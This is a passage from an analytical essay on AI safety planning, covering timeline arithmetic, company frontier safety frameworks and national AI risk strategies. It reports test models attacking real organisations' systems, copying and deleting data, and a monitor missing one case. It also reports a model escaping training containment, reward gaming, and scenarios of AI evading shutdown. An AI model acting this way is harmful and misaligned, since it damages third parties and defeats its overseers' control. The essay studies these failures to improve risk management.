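Readers raised several objections when Ord posted the essay on a forum. One argued that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, which is more dangerous and also easier to plan for because less will have changed. This reader added that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, whereas work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI arrives early. Another disputed that specialists hedge well against early arrival, since much of their research would not be finished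 in time and few of them work on gaining more time. A third found Ord's milestones too vague, because people could argue for years about whether AI "could take over". Ord replied that a precise milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, would need a second forecast to connect it to the dangers that matter.

The first objection has become stronger since March. If the chance of AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028 is at least 35%, a project that produces results in 2031 and is useless once such AI exists keeps at most 65% of its value, and probably much less. The case for slow projects is weaker but still stands, particularly if governments or companies do slow AI down. Mowshowitz, whose test for plans is close to Ord's, thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that AI will arrive after 2027, or if it assumes that AI will arrive in 2027 and has no fallback if it takes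 longer.

### A race between two uncertain dates

Safety planning compares two dates, and reducing each to a single number loses information about both. Suppose the time needed to finish some piece of safety work is lognormal, with a median of 3 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the time until a dangerous capability arrives is also lognormal but less certain, with a median of 4 years and a log standard deviation of 0.9. A plan based on the medians has a year to spare.

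If the two times are independent, the logarithm of their ratio follows a bell curve with a mean of ln(3/4), or −0.29, and a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.9²), or 1.03. The safety work finishes too late when this logarithm is above zero, which happens about 39% of the time. It is more than a year late in 26% of cases.

The apparent margin depends on which measure the planner calls the base case:

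| Measure | Safety work finished (years) | Dangerous capability arrives (years) | Apparent margin (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.3 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Median | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 |

Three planners could agree completely about both distributions and still report that safety work will be ready seven months late, a year early, or more than two and a half years early, depending on which summary statistic they use. The mean gives the largest margin because a few very late arrivals pull it up, but those don't help in futures where the capability comes early. The mean was the cautious choice in the earlier example of yearly losses, but it is the least cautious of the three here because the long tail is on the safe side.

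The risk also depends on how widely the times are spread around their medians. If both log standard deviations were 0.2, the chance of finishing late with the same year to spare would be 15% instead of 39%. The assumption of independence matters less here. If AI tools sped up both kinds of work, so that the logarithms of the two times had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would fall only from 39% to 36%.

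The same arithmetic can help compare policies. Cutting the median time for the safety work from 3 years to 2 lowers the chance of finishing late from 39% to 25%. Delaying the dangerous capability by a year, whenever it would otherwise have arrived, lowers it to 26%. A planner who looked only at the base case would see no need for either policy, because the work already seems to finish on time. Formal methods exist for choosing between such hedges, but even this simple calculation shows how much each could reduce the risk. The inputs are invented, and real ones would be disputed, especially the spread of possible dates for the capability.

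### What a single story is good for

A probability distribution shows when an event might happen, but not what decisions it would require or who would have to make them. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a single detailed story because working through the whole sequence of events made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They compare this exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

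Critics can dispute a concrete scenario point by point, and its writers can check it later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. By August 2026 the estimate was 70% to 90%. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast that AGI might arrive at any time between 2027 and 2050 would be much harder to grade.

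Each detail added to the scenario makes its exact sequence of events less likely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a "work of fiction". Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will dismiss the whole concern, because so much of the press reported an illustration as a prediction. A vivid story can also become a new base case, as influenza did for British pandemic planners, and lead people to prepare for one disaster at the expense of others.

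Writing out a single scenario can still reveal that a plan is missing. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a hopeful ending that would work even if making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They could not find a believable one, because it required more cooperation between the US and China than they thought realistic. The ending they published depends partly on luck. In July 2026, as Axios reported, the group proposed a verified slowdown agreed between the US and China, which would delay superintelligence until 2040.

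## What do AI companies' plans assume?

A slowdown in 2027 or later would have to start with the companies that build the models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published frontier safety frameworks and strategy documents that describe how they expect AI to develop. They write about catastrophe openly and often, but it is much harder to find out how likely they think a catastrophe is, or how much protection they would consider enough.

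### A problem that more time can solve

Anthropic set out its three scenarios in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control systems more capable than people, so nobody should build them. Anthropic gave no probabilities and didn't pick one scenario as its forecast. It warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It concluded that it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had good evidence otherwise.

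Anthropic's strategy in 2026 fits the intermediate scenario best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its CEO, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and the Hugging Face intrusion showed what badly aligned models can do together. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he believes that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

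The earlier example of a race between two uncertain dates partly supports him. Delaying the dangerous capability by a year cut the chance of finishing the safety work too late from 39% to 26%, and a two-year delay would cut it to 15%. But in that example the safety work always succeeds eventually. If there is also a one in ten chance that no method works, as in the pessimistic scenario, the chance of being unprepared after a two-year delay is about 24%, and no delay can bring it below 10%.

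Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, addresses this possibility in brackets, saying he believes that people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He does not specify there what evidence would make the company stop. A specific test would be useful because, as Anthropic itself warned in 2023, the evidence might arrive late.

Google DeepMind has listed its assumptions explicitly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives five:

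- Developers will keep building AI in roughly the current way.
- AI will not stop improving when it matches the best humans.
- Nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, and it could be by 2030.
- AI may speed up its own development.
- Progress is approximately continuous, meaning that abilities don't jump when computing power and research effort grow gradually.

DeepMind's approach relies heavily on continuity, the assumption that AI abilities grow without sudden jumps as inputs increase, because the company hopes to find the flaws in its safety methods on one generation of models and fix them before the next. Progress that is smooth relative to inputs can still speed up in calendar time. If a company tests its models every three months and progress doubles in speed, as METR estimated it had at Anthropic, each interval contains what used to be six months of progress. If abilities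 did jump, a company could encounter a dangerous one before it had seen a milder version to practise on.

OpenAI similarly expects that models will soon do most security work, so that safeguards keep up with capabilities. These are all reasonable central cases, but a jump in ability, an unsolvable alignment problem or weak defending models would each leave the company with less time than it had planned for.

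### Disasters with a size but no probability

Amodei does discuss severe outcomes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he warned of casualties "potentially in the millions or more" and ranked AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk. By September he was worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly aligned as those at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This warning includes a timeframe and a damage estimate but no probability, and the timeframe is for when a swarm might be able to do this, not for when one would.

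OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also quantifies the harm it is meant to prevent as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document for legal compliance, cautions that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train models, inspect them and hold them back. He is right about that, but it is a reason to give several probabilities, one for each strategy, instead of none. The chance that a dam will fail also depends on how engineers build it, but they can still estimate it for each design. Somebody choosing between a six-month slowdown and a two-year one needs some idea of how much each would lower the risk.

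Anthropic does publish a verbal estimate. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company's August 2026 risk report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The direction of the change is useful to know, but readers can't tell its size, because the same words could describe a doubling of the risk or a hundredfold increase.

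### What a capability threshold does to the tail

Safety frameworks mostly don't use probabilities, because they base action on a model's abilities. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards ["sufficiently minimize"] the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

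A trigger based on test results suits a danger with no loss data. People who disagree about whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 can still agree to act when a model passes a certain test. The trigger can also work before anything has gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the model's development because it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

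A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold will act much earlier than one that goes by its best estimate. Suppose the threshold is a score of 70 on some test, and a model's true ability differs from its measured score by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. A company that goes by its best estimate does nothing when a model scores 65, although there is about a 16% chance that the model is really over the threshold. A company that acts unless it is 95% sure the model is under the threshold starts acting at about 62. The second company is planning for the bad end of the range instead of the base case. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar margin, with an alert that should go off early enough to cover progress until the next test.

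Thresholds also lose information about models just below them, which can still do harm, particularly if a company runs them very often. Suppose a company makes 10,000 test runs with models below the threshold, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious escape, and one run with a model above it, with a 1 in 50 chance. The chance of at least one escape across the 10,000 runs is nearly 10%, almost five times the 2% chance from the single run. Something like this happened in 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, and no OpenAI model before it had the Critical designation, so the models that broke in were below the level at which the framework requires safeguards against such abilities during development.

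Very different risks above the threshold can get the same rating. Two models might both be Critical even though a failure of safeguards would cost $1 billion with one and $1 trillion with the other. OpenAI could decide that "sufficiently" minimizing the risk means much stronger protection for the second model, but the wording doesn't require this. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

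A danger also has to fit a category before it can have a threshold. OpenAI requires, among other criteria, that the risk in a tracked category be plausible and measurable. It is hard to see how a threshold could work without something to measure, but the rule, like Britain's likelihood floor, tends to exclude new and poorly understood dangers. OpenAI keeps a second list of some of these dangers, such as models that deliberately hide their abilities, which it studies without firm thresholds.

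METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic has weakened this commitment. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised a pause in that situation, but Version 3, from February 2026, drops the promise to stop regardless of what rivals are doing. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument for the change is that if only careful companies stop, careless ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the change makes Anthropic's response to the worst case depend on its competitors.

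### How outside researchers scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI checked twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned that practice into 65 weighted criteria and scored each company on every criterion, supporting each score with quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest with 34% overall, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

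They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk modelling means working out, step by step, how a hazard could lead to harm. The researchers want companies to use it to justify their thresholds, by showing that if a model reaches a given ability and the required safeguards are in place, the remaining risk is below a maximum the company chose in advance. Every company scored below 25% on defining that maximum. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because they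 concentrate on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment appears in a published document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a low score does not show that a company is behaving dangerously. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic and OpenAI have also revised their frameworks since December 2025.

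The peer ceiling partly answers the objection that companies can't be expected to do what nobody knows how to do. Each part of the ceiling reflects something at least one company already does, so the gap between 18% and the overall ceiling of 54% is hard to attribute to a lack of scientific knowledge. The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks or airlines. The objection is stronger for risk analysis, where combining the best existing practices would still yield only 39%.

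Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, try to separate these explanations. They sort unsolved problems by whether scientists lack agreement, new AI practices clash with established risk management, or companies haven't done what everybody agrees on. Established safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a framework built on abilities alone covers only part of it. Most existing AI standards, however, predate general-purpose models, whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The two papers share an author, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, so they are not entirely independent.

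### The tests that were supposed to be offline

All of these frameworks depend on testing, and a company has to assume that the tests themselves are safe. Some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 were not. In these tests, Anthropic gives a model a fictional scenario and asks it to retrieve a secret from another machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular, had left them connected, and the models entered real organisations' systems. In one case, a model attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, copying user data in bulk and deleting records.

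Anthropic looked for such cases in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR came across runs with internet access that the review had missed, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe.

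The first three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those in the original search. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a sample of 10,000 would have a 35% chance. Spot checks are good for learning what a typical run looks like, but they could easily have kept missing these incidents.

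Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety engineering goal. Anthropic's tests would not have met that standard if it were applied to intrusions instead of deaths.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. Researchers replayed the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when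 the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had originally worked out that its surroundings were real and stopped at once, but it kept attacking in most replays, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The new monitors that block actions live caught them reliably. But the new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor that read that reasoning also concluded that everything was simulated. A plan that counted the model's judgment and the monitor as independent safeguards would have been badly wrong, just as a PERT analysis is wrong when it treats tasks as independent but their delays share a cause.

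Several changes since then make the tests less dependent on any one assumption. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, to monitor runs live, and to confirm that the challenge is solvable, since models look for ways around tasks they can't complete. Prompts should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the environment is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, whereas the old wording would be false and may lead a model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

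In a replication of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the replication really is a simulation. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack and released models have further safeguards. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. But its pre-release testing had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

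### What the companies have given up

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. On 28 September, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

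The escape shows the limits of the hardening OpenAI had done over the summer, and the company's later plan prepares more for failure. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes training the company's frontier models without a live internet connection while its strongest models continually test the containment. If the containment fails, a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The August plan had allowed staff up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm was false. The 35-second limit covers only the time after someone has decided to halt the job, so the human decision may still be the slowest step.

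Anthropic has also given up development time, some of it before its incidents came to light. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After the incidents it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

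A company that cared only about its base case would have had little reason to do most of this. Still, the largest interruptions mostly came after something had gone wrong. The best counterexample is the slowdown of Astra, where a threshold led OpenAI to act on a possible problem. Pausing after an incident is a sensible way to deal with failures that a company can survive and learn from, but it offers no protection against a failure that the company can't survive.

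Outsiders also question whether the companies should be making these decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this concern. Anthropic has committed, without waiting for its rivals, to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. But the industry-wide slowdown would need common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an understanding with authoritarian governments. Some of the common limits would be legally difficult without government support. Amodei concedes that some of these steps may be much harder than others.

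## Do national AI strategies prepare for severe outcomes?

A slowdown of the kind Amodei proposes would need help from governments, which would also have to deal with the consequences if the companies' safeguards failed. In Britain's formal system for disaster planning, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each serious risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The method is meant to make planners look beyond the most likely outcome, but they had prepared for the wrong worst case when COVID-19 arrived.

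### How one worst case became the plan

The National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It scores the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5. Likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for malicious acts. A likelihood score of 5 means a chance above 25%, and a score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%. If the assessment's minimum likelihood is still 1 in 100,000 per year, two natural hazards can both score 1 even though one is 40 times as likely as the other.

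According to an official note on the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every risk gets a worst case so that the assessment doesn't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Each worst case must be challenging but plausible, and based on evidence such as intelligence reports or historical precedent.

The inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) shows what this method produced for infectious diseases. There were only two scenarios, with these numbers of deaths:

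| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. In the first scenario, planners had allowed for many more deaths than that, but from a different kind of disaster. The second scenario allowed for far fewer.

The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because their effect was hard to predict, and planners came to treat mass illness as inevitable. The 2019 scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. Neither scenario gave anyone a reason to build a tracing system for millions of cases.

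The low figure for other diseases came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. The expert committee behind the scenario had called an outbreak of that size likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The health department nonetheless based its worst case on SARS alone, which limited it to a few hundred deaths. The assessments also referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

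Even for influenza, the probability and the death toll described different events. A briefing for Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in 2018 gave a 3% chance of a pandemic each year, based on three in the twentieth century, and a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. The 3% was the chance of any influenza pandemic, and the briefing gave no probability for the worst case. The deadliest of the three pandemics, in 1918, killed an estimated 228,000 people in Britain.

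Hallett, a former judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She criticised the reliance on one scenario, the failure to plan for stopping the disease, and the weak connection between assessing risks and building the means to deal with them. Planners had also neglected vulnerable people and the knock-on effects of both a pandemic and the government's response to it. Lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in output between February and April 2020, a risk nobody had assessed in advance.

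An official review had warned in 2010 that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction, and this more or less happened. Planners had replaced the most likely value with a pessimistic one, but they still had a single value. Raising that value from 750,000 deaths to 820,000 did not prepare them for a different disease.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that planning for everything was unreasonable. Her staff lacked the capacity to write several scenarios for each pandemic risk, and the system relied on building general capabilities that it could adapt quickly. Hallett accepted that no government can foresee everything, but thought SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She recommended a wider range of scenarios and less weight on likelihood. Civil Service World's *Covid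 Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, similarly thought ministers had responded slowly because they focused too much on how likely the worst case was.

A government that prepares for several unlikely versions of every risk still has to consider how likely each one is when deciding which to fund.

The UK government (2025) broadly agreed with the inquiry's recommendations and described new plans for individual catastrophic risks, which specify trigger points, decision-makers and the data they need. But *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) still describes one reasonable worst case per risk. Pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission, and the register includes a "disease X", caused by an unknown pathogen, with a 5% to 25% chance of occurring within five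 years. The old figure of 3% a year works out at 14% over five years, which is within the new range, so officials have changed the kind of pandemic they plan for much more than its assessed likelihood.

### Where AI appears in the risk register

The British government classes AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess chronic risks separately from acute ones, such as floods and terrorist attacks, but they also have to show how AI could make acute risks worse. AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, for example.

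The chronic category suits job losses and declining trust, but it is a poor fit for a sudden loss of control over an AI system, which would be an emergency. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister's answer, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), made no commitment but said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) includes them in its own AI risk register. The answer gave no likelihood, impact or planned response. A second answer, DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged that many experts take the possibility of losing control seriously.

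The Cabinet Office's July 2026 report on resilience has one paragraph on AI, which covers jobs, cyberattacks and deepfakes. That month, Fortune (2026) reported on a campaign for the government to formally recognise AI as a security threat. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the campaign with the group ControlAI.

There are reasons to keep loss of control out of a general register. Local emergency planners can't make an AI model safe, and the government already prepares for consequences that many disasters share. A town that can manage a week without electricity is better prepared for an AI attack on the grid, even if nobody there has thought about AI. But Hammond's defence of the old system also relied on general capabilities, which did not include mass contact tracing. An AI emergency might also require something that no plan for power cuts provides, such as a way to find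 and shut down copies of a model running in several countries.

### Four strategies and four questions

Britain's main AI plan is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) updated. The original assumes rapid progress and aims to help Britain benefit from it through more computing power, better access to data and faster adoption. On severe risks, it mostly recommends continued support for the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Neither the plan nor the public entries in the risk registers estimate how likely a catastrophe is or specify what would trigger a change of course.

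The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI as a race that the country must win. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, finds that the plan ties national advantage to rapid development and deployment. The plan also names severe dangers, including AI help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Its planned responses include government testing of frontier models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and better preparation for AI incidents. But it doesn't estimate how likely these dangers are or state what test result would justify slowing down.

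In the EU, the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 covers investment, computing power and skills, while the AI Act deals with severe risks. Of the four governments, the EU comes closest to requiring an estimate of likelihood and severity, but it asks companies to make that estimate. The Act's duties are mainly about preventing harm from a model and do not cover how a member state would keep its hospitals running if prevention fails.

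China's strategy also combines rapid adoption with risk management. Jackson describes an "AI+" policy from 2025 that aims to integrate AI very broadly into the economy and calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The five-year plan published in 2026 adds a system for managing risk over the whole life of an AI product. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, names AI among the risks for officials to guard against. These are the right topics for an emergency plan, but listing them does not establish who would act or when.

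| Strategy | Central case | Severe outcomes | Likelihood and size | Action and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Win a race through speed | AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | No estimate | Testing, screening and incident response, but no trigger for slowing down |
| Britain | Rapid progress rewards investment and adoption | Mostly in separate risk registers | No public estimate for loss of control | Research institute, but no public trigger |
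| EU | Investment makes Europe competitive | In the AI Act and its code of practice | Companies estimate them | Legal duties on companies |
| China | AI spreads through the economy | Broad safety and security risks | No estimate | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with few details |

Covering severe risks in a separate document can be sensible, since the people who plan data centres need not also plan for pandemics. But the arrangement fails if nothing in the risk document can change the growth plan. None of the four growth plans specifies what evidence would make its government slow down, so one department could conclude that loss of control had become likely while another kept expanding computing power as planned.

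### Official work on several futures

Some parts of government plan for more than one future. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments five futures to test their policies against. Its method dates from 2023, when the office identified five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update treats labour displacement and adoption as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six.

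| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Little economic gain, and most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Cheap, widely available models, and frequent cyberattacks |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Economic boom, with humans overseeing most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread job losses, with profits flowing overseas |
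| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Rapid growth, and severe risks from misaligned systems |

Severe harm also occurs outside the fastest scenario. In Open Frontier, progress slows but rogue systems still gather resources and evade shutdown, so a department that expected progress to slow would still have a reason to prepare. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) quotes the description of Take-Off, in which AI systems have "concealed goals to resist control and gain influence" and significant control over critical systems.

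The office deliberately gives no likelihoods. This discourages departments from planning only for the most likely scenario, but it does not help them decide how much to spend on each one. The scenarios may also assume AI will advance too slowly. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. That date already looks late compared with Lifland and his colleagues' November 2026 forecasts, although the milestones differ.

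The OECD has a similar set of four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerating progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents them, and this work informed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scenarios like these give governments a common account of the uncertainty, but each government still has to decide what to do in each scenario.

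*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, goes further by suggesting a response to each scenario. The report comes from a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held in March 2025 with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. The scenarios range from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. The report suggests promoting AI adoption and strengthening cyber defences if progress stalls, and cooperating internationally to prevent anyone from building an uncontrollable superintelligence.

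The report recommends preparing for artificial general intelligence or superintelligence within five years, and warns that it could take only one or two. This comes close to a plan for the tail, though Canada could not carry out the most important part, preventing uncontrollable superintelligence, alone. That would probably require agreement among all the governments with authority over the leading AI companies. The report therefore suggests that other countries start preparing agreements that the US and China could join later.

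A government can also prepare for several futures to stay competitive. Horton (2026) reports that researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute want the government to prepare for advances from specialised models and hybrid systems as well as from larger models. They worry that rivals could overtake a country that planned for only one technical path. A government can therefore plan for many scenarios and still give little attention to catastrophe.

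### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson offers governments a selfish reason to manage AI risk. Jackson expects frequent accidents as companies add unpredictable AI agents to systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. Success in a long competition depends on the benefits of AI minus the damage from these accidents. A country that develops advanced AI first could therefore fall behind one that adopts it later but suffers less damage.

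In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up's costs are 5% lower than the winner's. Suppose that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the runner-up starts three years late. The time it needs to catch up depends heavily on how costly the accidents are:

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | Runner-up moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 543 years |
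| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 63 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 10 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start |

A small advantage in resilience matters a great deal when costs nearly cancel the benefits, but hardly at all when costs are low. Jackson acknowledges that resilience is less critical in milder scenarios. Incidents so far have had fairly modest costs, so someone who expects that to continue has little reason to give up a head start for a 5% saving. The calculation also assumes that the runner-up eventually gets equally good technology and that the winner can't use its lead to prevent this.

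The argument covers only part of the problem, because Jackson concentrates on futures between abundance and extinction. Even the largest individual accidents in the examples fall well below a national catastrophe. A government persuaded by it would invest in backup systems and incident response, which would also help in some worse disasters, but would have no particular reason to pay for protection against a disaster that ended the competition.

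The opposing view is that a country is more likely to be harmed by falling behind on AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves list economic and military decline from slow adoption among the security risks. In two of the British government's scenarios, countries that adopt AI faster gain higher living standards and more military power than the rest. A country without advanced AI might also have less influence over how others build it, and less money to spend on resilience.

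A serious argument for planning on the central case is that a likely, moderate loss can outweigh an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose that excessive caution carries a 40% chance of losing 5% of national income, while racing ahead carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys half of it. The average losses are 2% and 0.5%, so racing ahead looks better. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% instead, its average loss is 2.5% and the ranking reverses. None of the national strategies includes an estimate of either probability, so readers can't use them to tell which ranking is right.

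The two goals also conflict less than the example suggests. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that more reliable AI would spread faster because businesses and consumers would trust it. They point to nuclear power in the US, which lost public support after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A serious AI accident could likewise make a country fall behind.

### What the law requires

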